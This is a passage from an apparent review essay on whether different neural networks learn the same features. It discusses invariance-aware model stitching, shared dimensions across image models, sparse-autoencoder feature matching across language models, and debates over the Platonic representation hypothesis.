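For the last of these, they stitched on pictures that contained both the pixels and the normal contents, so each network had its cues. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at the later layers for all four front models. So did direct matching, which confirms that leaving out the labels isn't enough. In the new test, agreement fell more sharply with each step down the list, and for the shortcut network it soon dropped to chance. Even changing the seed reduced agreement somewhat, so ordinary stitching had probably made separate training runs look more alike than they are.

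T can also learn a shortcut that neither network has. Athanasiadis and colleagues joined two networks that had never been trained on the coloured pixels, but added the pixels to the pictures used to train T. With ordinary stitching, the hybrids came to rely on the pixels whichever objective T was trained on. With the artificial pictures, this reliance nearly disappeared in most cases. A researcher who used ordinary stitching could therefore conclude that both models have a feature that only the joining layer learned.

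### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify pictures correctly despite tiny changes designed to fool it. With the new test, Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between networks trained this way and ordinary ones, which earlier stitching work had found to be functionally similar. Pairs of adversarially trained networks agreed more than pairs of ordinary networks or mixed pairs did.

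This is some evidence that networks share more when they are trained on deliberately altered inputs. Such training discourages features that a tiny change to the picture can reverse, but it does little against large-scale shortcuts. In these experiments, the changes to the small photographs altered each pixel by at most about 3% of its range, which is too little to replace a river with a car park. Adversarially trained networks could therefore agree closely and still all rely on the water.

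Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true measure of functional similarity to check their test against, so they judge it by whether the results match reasonable expectations. They studied only image classifiers. No single way of training T was best for every architecture, and the ways that gave the highest agreement tended to let T exploit more unseen shortcuts. T also failed a basic check: when they joined a large vision transformer to itself and trained T to copy its output probabilities, T did not find the trivial solution of changing nothing. Low agreement can therefore reflect poor training of T rather than a real difference between the models.

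### From a successful join to a shared feature

The table gives the results we would expect if T worked perfectly, for two networks and a set of photographs in which water appears only with otters.

| What the two networks rely on | Ordinary stitching | Invariance-aware stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Both on body shape | succeeds | succeeds |
| One on body shape, the other on water | succeeds | fails |
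| Both on water | succeeds | succeeds |

Success in ordinary stitching supports only the conclusion that, on these photographs, the front layer separates the labels in a way that T and the end model can use. Failure can be more informative. Balogh and Jelasity still accept task training as a way to show that two layers are not similar, because it allows T to produce the right labels even without matching the layers' representations. But that inference requires some confidence that T was trained well.

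Invariance-aware stitching can support the stronger conclusion that the networks respond to and ignore much the same things in a picture. This makes it a useful check on whether a feature really is shared. But it can't distinguish the first row of the table from the last, because two networks that use the same shortcut also ignore the same things.

Both methods also compare whole layers, but the claim is about individual features. A layer may contain hundreds of features, and T can succeed by using a few of them. To test one feature, a researcher could remove it from the front model's activations, retrain T and see whether the penalty rises. Even then, a small rise might only mean that T was using another feature that appears with otters in the same photographs.

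## Which features recur across architectures and training objectives?

Researchers have matched individual features across networks since at least 2015, when Li and colleagues paired the units of image classifiers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues introduced the term "universality" for the hypothesis that different networks converge on the same features and circuits (sets of connected features that together carry out a computation). Their evidence came largely from the early layers of image models. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed and found that only a small share of neurons recurred. More recent studies mostly match something other than neurons.

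### Scoring 162 image models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compares 162 image models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 of other kinds. Some learned from labels, some from captions and some from pictures alone. The researchers showed all of them the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and then took five steps:

1. For each model, take the activations just before the final layer and compute the similarity of every pair of photographs, exp(−d²/2σ²). Here d is the distance between their activations, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
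2. Approximate this table of similarities by W·Wᵀ, where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a "dimension". One dimension might have high values for photographs of food and low values for the rest.
3. Pair one model's 50 dimensions with another's by the Hungarian algorithm, scoring each pair by its squared cosine.
4. Correct each match for chance. Columns without negative numbers always overlap a little, so shuffle the photographs 1,000 times and find the level a that only 5% of chance matches exceed. A match of s then counts as (s − a)/(1 − a), or as zero if s is below a.
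5. Average the corrected matches over the other 161 models.

For example, a match of 0.40 with a chance level of 0.10 counts as 0.33. The models' activation spaces don't need to be aligned, because each dimension is a list of values for the same photographs.

The 8,100 dimensions scored from 0.0003 to 0.54, with a mean of about 0.20. Perfect agreement is not attainable here. Even when the researchers factorised one model's table several times from different starting points, the typical dimension matched itself across runs at only 0.84. The best score is 64% of that practical ceiling. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous because it could mean a near-perfect counterpart in half of the other models or a mediocre one in all of them. Only the second would count as a counterpart "in most of the panel".

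The ranking of models by average score depended little on the choice of photographs and models. It correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from a second collection of photographs, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from odd angles. Using a random fifth of the models gave almost the same ranking as using all of them.

Untrained networks are a stricter baseline than shuffled photographs. The researchers scored 79 networks with random weights against one another and got an average of 0.22, slightly higher than the average for trained models. The two averages come from different panels of networks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but passing the same photographs through different random networks is clearly enough to produce this much agreement without any learning. Learning does change the content of the shared dimensions. When scored against the trained models, the untrained networks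 averaged only 0.05, barely above the 0.03 for pure noise.

### What the shared dimensions contain

For each of 1,059 representative dimensions, online raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest values and decided whether these had a concept in common, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. For 80% of the most shared dimensions, the photographs had a concept in common, with or without a similar appearance. Purely visual dimensions were about equally frequent at every level of sharing.

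Individual raters agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time, so the researchers also tried to predict each dimension without raters. Word embeddings of the object names predicted shared dimensions better than unshared ones (predictability and sharing correlated at 0.62), but simple image statistics such as colour and contrast did not (0.00). All 12 photographs of an object also tended to have similar values on shared dimensions, while values on the least shared dimensions varied mostly within a category.

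Knowing that a dimension has a clear concept doesn't tell us which cue the models use for it. One fairly widely shared dimension, with a score of 0.29, groups plants, trees and fruit, mostly in green surroundings, and all ten raters said its images had both a concept and an appearance in common. Another, with a score of 0.30, has photographs of food at the top, and a language model described many of the dishes as being on white plates or in bowls. The plate may be a cue for food, as the river is for otters. The ratings can't settle this, because someone looking at 64 plates of food will reasonably answer "food".

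Conceptual content also depends on the layer. Near the input, raters called only 3% of dimensions purely conceptual and another 14% mixed, yet average agreement there was 0.38, nearly twice as high as at the end of the network. Each depth was scored separately, so this comparison is rough. The early agreement fits Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that early layers are interchangeable. At every depth, though, the more widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret.

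Shared dimensions are no more important than unshared ones to the models that have them. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's table of similarities. This loss was essentially unrelated to sharing (the correlation was 0.01 over all dimensions and typically 0.08 within a model). Explaining a model by its shared dimensions alone would therefore leave out much of its structure. The researchers measured effects on the similarity table, not on the model's output, and did not intervene on features, so the study doesn't establish whether shared dimensions are causes in the model.

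### Which differences between models matter?

Some of the models differ in only one respect, which allows controlled comparisons of their average scores.

| What differs | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet | No significant difference |
| Training task | 23 networks with the same architecture and pictures | Large difference: highest for recognising objects and scenes, lowest for tasks such as removing noise |
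| Method of learning without labels | 10 networks | Contrastive methods higher, but not significantly (p = 0.065) |
| Pictures alone, captions, or both | 9 transformers | Captions lowest, but not significantly |
| Size of ImageNet version | 6 with 1,000 categories, 6 with about 21,000 | No difference |
| Collection of web images | 7 models trained on captions | Less variation than among seven random models |
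| Subject of the photographs | 4 networks | Faces 0.06, scenes 0.09, varied objects 0.10 to 0.11 |

Accuracy on ImageNet and number of parameters didn't predict sharing either. The researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for the training objective than for the architecture. The type of training task explained about 60% of the variation among the 23 networks that differed only in task. The gap between contrastive and other label-free methods was also large. With ten networks and a correction for multiple tests, even a large gap can fall short of statistical significance.

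Comparisons across training datasets matter most for the claim, because only new data can expose a shortcut, but they are also the narrowest. The larger ImageNet largely includes the smaller one. The seven web collections all contain captioned pictures from the internet, where food probably appears on plates about equally often. We would expect similar scores across these collections whether the models learned causes or the same shortcuts. The four networks trained on different subjects differ more, but their datasets also differ in size, and all four scored well below the average of the full panel.

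### Do shared dimensions reflect the visual world?

The researchers suggest that shared dimensions reflect the visual world rather than the design of any particular model. If so, they reason, brains shaped by the same world should represent similar things. They tested this with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, in two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models.

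The human data were 4.6 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out, and the correlation was 0.76. These correlations compare whole models, so a third factor, such as how well a model's training suits photographs of objects, could raise both sharing and prediction. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids that problem. The more shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of the human choices and the less shared half predicted 37%, where guessing gives 33%. The more shared half also predicted the monkey recordings better.

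A rival explanation is that the models and raters agree because both have learned the same human categories. People chose the 1,854 kinds of object, framed the photographs, and wrote the labels and captions that many of the models learned from. People also supplied the ratings and the odd-one-out judgments.

The monkey data are the best evidence against this, because the monkeys were never taught the names of 1,854 objects. When the researchers adjusted for how closely each model's dimensions follow the object categories, the correlation with the monkey data stayed about the same (0.76), while the correlation with human judgments fell to 0.58. Sharing among untrained networks had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the monkey data (0.06), but it did correlate with how well they predicted human judgments (0.67), so image statistics and architecture may account for part of the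 human result. Human labels don't seem to be necessary either, because the transformers trained on pictures alone scored no lower than those trained on captions.

Another result fits both explanations. Nine models were trained further to match human similarity judgments, and sharing rose in eight of them, from an average of 0.20 to 0.26. If people see the world as it is, training on their judgments should bring models closer to the world and so to each other. But sharing would also be expected to rise if the models have mostly absorbed human categories.

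A better test would measure whether models agree about differences within a category, such as between two otters. The researchers tried this and found agreement no better than chance, but they consider the test too weak to be conclusive because it used only 12 photographs per category. They also acknowledge that their models mostly suit tasks people find useful and their photographs show everyday objects.

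The evidence therefore favours the view that these features are connected to the visual world and not only to human labels. But the visual world also includes white plates and the water around an otter, and a monkey that has seen the same photographs could represent both.

### Transformers and Mamba

Studies of recurring features in language models usually compare SAE features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared two small models with different architectures. Pythia is a transformer, which has direct access to all the earlier words in a text, while Mamba carries forward a running summary of them. Both were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and both split text into the same tokens.

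Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model, and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activations correlated with it most strongly. For comparison, they repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from another seed, in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia, and in equally sparse random features.

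| Where they searched for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Pythia with another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features | below 0.2 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806, so the SAEs account for more of the shortfall than the seed or the architecture does. Changing the architecture as well as the seed lowers the average by only a further 0.044. This may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for the best match. Neurons matched far less well, with an average of 0.291.

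Individual features also vary widely around the average. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, while others had only weakly correlated counterparts. Wang and colleagues observed that the correlation depends on a feature's complexity as well as on how similar the two features' meanings are. They therefore prefer to compare the correlation of a feature's best match in Mamba with that of its best match in the other Pythia model. The difference was under 0.05 for more than 60% of features.

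Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. These results are good evidence that the features don't depend much on the transformer architecture. But both models were trained on the Pile, so the features could still depend on quirks of that dataset.

Lan and colleagues (2024) likewise paired SAE features from different language models by how strongly their activations correlated. According to later work on shared dictionaries, this method matches only a minority of features. It also requires models that split text into the same tokens.

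Models with the same general architecture can solve the same task differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Sun and Toneva made variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then checked whether one model's variants could be distinguished from another's by the similarity of their representations. A score of 1 means they could not. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. So a match between features would not by itself show that two models compute or use those features in the same way.

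### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Joint training avoids the matching step. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) built "universal SAEs" for a small set of image models. Each training step computes features from one randomly chosen model and uses them to reconstruct the activations of every model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with one to two billion parameters.

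Each model keeps its own encoder and decoder, but the entries in the dictionary are common to all four. In half of the training steps, the method scales the models' feature activations to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. In the other half, one random model chooses the 128 features for everyone. Training then minimises two kinds of error:

(error in rebuilding each model from its own features) + (error in rebuilding each model from another model's features)

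Both the selection and the second error can create agreement. Suppose one model has a feature for rivers and another has nothing like it. If the first model's river feature occupies entry 500 and is selected, entry 500 becomes available to the second model on exactly the same passages. Minimizing the second error then pushes the two encoders to activate it with matching strength. A researcher who later found a high correlation for entry 500 might only be measuring agreement that the training produced.

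Ognev and colleagues checked for this by letting each model select its features independently. They also trained SAEs separately and then matched them, and tested SPARC, an earlier joint method. The table gives the correlation between models for the median feature.

| Method | Joint selection | Each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |

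SPARC looks better than SharedSAE only when active features are selected jointly across models. When each model's features are selected separately, SPARC's median agreement is zero. This overstates the failure, because about 7,600 frequently used features do agree, while many rare ones don't. Even so, the contrast shows that agreement under joint selection can be misleading.

SharedSAE's 0.79 is more convincing, though its encoders were still trained jointly. The 0.43 comes from separately trained SAEs, and it is a generous figure because each feature could be matched with its best partner even if that partner was already matched with another feature. Two SAEs trained on the same model reached only 0.77, so part of the gap between 0.43 and 0.79 probably comes from the instability of separate SAEs. Some of the gap also comes from the training objective, since removing the second error in an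 earlier version of the experiment lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

Shuffling the features while roughly preserving how often each model used them gave correlations of about zero, so chance doesn't explain the result. SharedSAE also scored 3.88 out of 4 on a measure of how evenly the four models use the features, but the shuffled features scored 3.65, which undermines that statistic.

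The median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia, which was not in the dictionary's training data. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the sharing is a property of the models, not of the shared training text. That conclusion is too strong, because the test changed only the text used for measurement, and any overlap in the four models' own training data remained.

They also froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. The shared features reconstructed the activations of Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after they had trained the dictionary, as accurately as the model's own SAE did. This shows that the dictionary isn't tied to the original four models. However, the new encoder learns to reproduce the features that the original models select, so its training can create some of the agreement that the method is meant to measure, as the joining layer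 can in stitching.

Shared features matched more closely across models in meaning than in effect. Ognev and colleagues described 90 features independently for each of four models, and for 88 of them all four descriptions named the same concept. They then added each of 280 features to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. For the median feature, the lists from two models overlapped by 19%, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement is somewhat higher, since one model may promote an English word where another promotes its Chinese equivalent.

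In a smaller test, 12 shared features were used to steer the writing of four models. A feature for geological layers moved all four towards that topic. Features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, had counterparts in all four models but did not steer any of them.

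## Do models of images and models of text converge on the same structure?

Language models that share a feature for the names of months may do so because they were trained on much the same text. That explanation seems to fail when one model was trained only on photographs and the other only on text. A photograph of an otter and a sentence about it both result from the same scene, which suggests but does not establish that whatever the two models have in common comes from the scene.

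### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this argument. It hypothesises that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the paper's causal picture, the world Z produces images X and text Y, and models of either recover more of Z as they grow. A dotted arrow from X to Y represents the possibility that a person writes the text while looking at the image.

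Huh and colleagues expect convergence for three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to find simple solutions. But a simple solution could rely on a shortcut as easily as on a cause. Huh and colleagues accept that shortcuts may work for a system built for one narrow purpose.

They also prove convergence for an idealised case. A contrastive learner has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. At its optimum, the dot product of their vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

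PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would if they were unrelated. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, two images have the same PMI as the two matching texts, so the image model and the text model end up with the same table of similarities.

The proof therefore concerns co-occurrence. If 5% of all scenes contain a river but 80% of otter scenes do, the PMI of otter and river is log(0.8/0.05), or about 2.8, in both modalities. Swapping a and b doesn't change the formula, so the shared table can't show which of them causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Barometers and storms would have a high PMI too, although barometers don't cause storms. Even if the hypothesis is entirely right, the models converge on a statistical model of the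 world, which isn't enough to show that a feature is causally meaningful.

The one-to-one assumption is also unrealistic. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a photograph. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It argues that representations couldn't converge to the proposed endpoint because that endpoint isn't itself a representation.

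### Two measures of similarity

To compare image models with language models, researchers need photographs with captions. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. The image model processes the photographs, the language model processes the captions, and each produces a table of similarities between the 1,024 items.

One way to compare the tables is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item i, find its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and average the fraction they share:

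overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The other is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the whole of both tables. Subtract each model's average activation, and let K and L be the resulting tables of dot products:

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, but they can disagree completely. Suppose each model places six items along a single line:

| | Otter | Beaver | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
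|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Text model | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1 for k = 1. But the image model puts the vehicles in the middle, and the text model puts the fruit there. In one dimension, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, which is 0.25. Randomly shuffling the captions would give an average of 0.2 on either measure, so the models agree perfectly on nearest neighbours but barely better than chance on CKA.

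CKA can also be high when nearest neighbours differ between models. For example, one model might place an otter, a beaver and a duck at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and a car, a lorry and a bus at 100, 101 and 103. If a second model swaps the beaver with the duck and the lorry with the bus, every item's nearest neighbour changes, but CKA is still above 0.99.

Huh and colleagues mainly measured agreement by the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models had in common. Language models that predicted text better also overlapped more with image models, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.1 in ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

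### Correcting for chance

Larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of units relative to the number of test items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

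Their correction works like the one used for the dimensions of the 162 image models, but it also accounts for the search over layers. They apply each shuffle of the captions to every layer and take the best score over all pairs of layers, so the threshold a real score must exceed allows for chance matches.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, with little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

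Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a trend. CKA's chance level is highest in layers whose activations vary along many dimensions, so the threshold tends to depend on those layers even when the best real match is in another layer. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its original sign. It is therefore still unclear whether the models converge in their overall arrangement.

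Another objection is that neighbour overlap ignores distances while CKA depends on them, so the contrast between the two may have little to do with local and global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a global measure that also ignores distances. The measure joins all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that both models share. For the same 204 pairs, this score generally rose with model size and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

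They then gave shared links less weight if the two models disagreed about their length. When a 1% mismatch removed nearly two-thirds of a link's weight, about 6% of the original agreement remained, both locally and globally. Some loss is inevitable under such a strict rule, but the increase in agreement with model size also flattened, which suggests that larger models don't converge on distances. The evidence for global convergence is also weaker than it looks, because the tree mostly repeats the local measure. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

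### Larger collections of photographs

Two models can agree on an item's nearest neighbour because a small collection offers few alternatives. Among 1,024 photographs, an otter's nearest neighbour may be a beaver because there is no second otter. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to a million items and then to 15 million. For one image model and one language model, the overlap in nearest neighbours at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, an image model may match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model may match its caption to one about the same make.

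When Shi and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead of a fixed number of items, the overlap was stable. They therefore attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale, since the ten nearest items out of 15 million are a much finer test than the ten nearest out of 1,024. They are right, but pairs of models from the same modality kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. The agreement between modalities is real but much coarser than the agreement within one.

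A model that recognises otters by their body shape and a model that recognises them by the river will both place most otter photographs near one another, so coarse agreement between models can't show which of these features a model uses.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better language models still align better with image models. Among 55 language models, the recent ones didn't follow the earlier trend when performance was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. With a million items, the trend disappeared when they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbors (k = 10) and returned when they compared the nearest 1%.

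Their last experiments used captioned ImageNet photographs and treated the agreement between image models as a ceiling for image–text agreement. Image–text agreement reached 83–92% of that ceiling by CKA, but only 51–58% by a stricter measure that ranks all the distances between items. They conclude that the modalities share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, when they ranked distances only within a category, agreement was 77–85% of the ceiling, which fits that conclusion less well. Some information about individual photographs does seem to be shared, although the captions in this test came from an AI model that had described each photograph at length.

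### Untrained networks

As with the 162 image models, untrained networks provide a stricter baseline than shuffling. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in subjects including mathematics, science and common sense, then repeated the comparison with randomly initialised versions of the models.

| | Trained models | Untrained models |
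|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 5) | 0.435 | 0.592 |

Chance overlap would be below 0.01 here, so correcting for shuffled pairs would still leave the untrained models looking very similar. This is probably because any transformer, even one with random weights, gives similar activations to texts that have a lot in common. On this evidence, training makes language models less alike.

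Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models converge as they represent reality more accurately. In mathematics, however, the pattern was reversed.

These results count against the hypothesis for language models, but they don't transfer directly to comparisons between image models and text models. An untrained image network and an untrained language model don't receive the same input, so they can't agree by both preserving its surface similarities. They might still agree a little, because captions that mention rivers tend to accompany pictures with a lot of blue.

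The same control matters when researchers compare models with brains. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and judged that together they support convergence. Several found that larger language models predict brain activity better. But in one study, comparing the models with untrained ones of the same size shrank this advantage or reversed it.

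### The best case for convergence

Some of the disappointing results may be due to poor captions. Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models on several collections of captioned images. They measured the correlation between a language model's neighbour overlap with an image model and its score on a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 with long, careful captions written by people, 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 with short synthetic ones. It was still 0.59 when the careful captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so length isn't the main reason for the difference.

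With good captions, the overlap also rose above 0.3. That is higher than for CLIP, whose image and text halves learned together from captioned pictures, but well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 items throughout, so their results support growing agreement at the coarse level but don't rule out the objection about finer distinctions.

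The most impressive evidence comes from interventions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether a direction from a language model would work inside an image model:

1. For each word, find the direction in a layer that most increases the language model's tendency to produce that word. Do the same for each answer or category in the image model.
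2. Using only some of the words, fit a rotation that carries the first model's directions onto the second's.
3. Rotate the direction for a word that was left out, add it to the second model's activations and see how the output changes.

Murphy and Brostow took the difference between a text-only model's representations of "elephant" and "dog" and rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures. When shown a photograph of a dog, that model now answered "elephant". But it had learned from images paired with text, so they repeated the test with 19 ImageNet classifiers trained without text. They fitted the rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others, after removing close relatives of the test categories from the fitting set. A rotated word direction raised the score of the matching category above almost all the others. Directions from the classifiers also worked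 in the language model.

This is agreement of usable function, the last of the five kinds, so the shared directions have causal effects in both models. The success of a simple rotation also fits a theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). If two modalities show the same world, and each training pair shows the same state of it, the solutions differ only by a rotation. Like the theorems about two views of a picture, this one does not require the shared states to cause the outcome.

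The classifiers weren't trained on sentences, but their training did depend on language, because people chose the 1,000 categories and named the object in each photograph. The experiment compares directions for those categories, so it shows that the two models arrange human categories in a similar way, but not which parts of a picture either model uses to recognise them.

### Are images and text independent witnesses?

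The test captions aren't independent of the photographs, because a person or a model wrote most of them from the photographs. If the photographer chose to show an otter in a river, the caption will probably mention the river. The dotted arrow in the causal picture represents this dependence, which lets the photographer's choices reach both models.

Huh et al. and Koepke et al. both found that richer captions increase the agreement. These captions give the language model more information about the scene, but also about how the photographer framed it. Bangachev et al. argue more generally that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement.

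The test captions can't be the whole explanation, because language models learn mostly from text that doesn't describe these photographs. But the same kinds of people produce the images and the text used for training. They photograph and write about otters swimming, but seldom otters asleep in a den. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement about broad categories unsurprising because the training data overlap on the internet. In triangulation terms, the two approaches have related biases. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make the models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

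Colour is a good test case because language models learn about it only from text. Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and another from language models. Both resembled a map of human colour perception. This agreement probably reflects something about the world. But people with human colour vision wrote the text, and engineers design cameras to record colours as people see them, so the agreement could come from light, from human eyes or from both.

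### What is the shared structure about?

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if a language model and an image model arranged everything identically, that wouldn't settle what their internal states represent. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs usually trigger a certain state, but a horse in poor light does too. We might say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes triggered by mistake, or that it correctly represents "dog, or horse in poor light". A record of what triggers the state fits both descriptions.

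A state that responds to otters in the river photographs could also represent the animal, the water around it or the combination. A second model with the same pattern of similarities has the same ambiguity, so a match between the two models can't show which of these the state represents.

Landau and Keren recognise that the hypothesis has a weaker reading, on which models share a statistical model of their observations and nothing follows about reality itself. They object to the stronger reading. They also cite the correction for chance as support, but this is less convincing because the correction tests whether two models are more alike than shuffled pairs would be, not what either model represents.

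Some philosophers answer Fodor by arguing that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that this function depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. In living things, evolution can give a state its function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning from success and failure can too, so the idea can also apply to neural networks. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what later parts of a model do with a state and how the state contributes to success at a task.

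Murphy and Brostow supply part of this evidence, since adding a direction shows how the later layers respond to it. But a direction that raises the "otter" score could be one the classifier normally activates when it detects water. Testing this would require showing the classifier images of an otter on dry concrete and of a river with no otter.

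## What are the features that only one model has?

Keeping only the features that most models share discards many others. How much is lost depends on why those features have no counterpart. A feature may be an accident of one network's training run, or it may be something real that the other networks didn't learn. It may also be present in the other networks but missed by the matching method. This last explanation is the easiest to check, because when SAEs trained on the same frozen model yield different features, the model can't be the reason.

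### One model, many dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. The figure was 42% for smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M. The share of features found in just one SAE fell slowly as they added seeds, and was still about 35% with nine SAEs.

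Some of these orphans look meaningful. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description predicted with 86.5% accuracy which passages would activate the feature, yet the feature's cosine similarity with its partner in the second SAE was only 0.10. On average, though, features found by more SAEs had better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

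The 30% is also partly a result of how they built the SAEs. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries for each input, and they found less overlap with larger dictionaries and larger k. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied k on the small model Pythia-70m. About 64% of features recurred in all three seeds at k = 64, and about 3% at k = 256, where most of the dictionary had stopped firing. Gerasimov and colleagues got 81% stable features on GPT-2 with an older design that penalises activity instead of capping it, compared with 52% for TopK, but the older design reconstructed the activations less accurately. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about TopK and report an average similarity of 0.80 between runs with suitable design choices. (An average can be high while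 many individual features go unmatched.)

The share of features that match also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same model, Gemma-2-2B. The share of strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. But even with 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder directions of 67% of features each identified the same counterpart in the reference SAE, though the cosine similarity was usually too low for a strict match. Many features that fail a strict test are therefore rough versions of features that the other SAE also has.

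### Reappearance probability

Counting a feature as shared or unshared on the basis of two runs is crude. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimated a reappearance probability for each feature, using one SAE as the anchor and 95 others for comparison:

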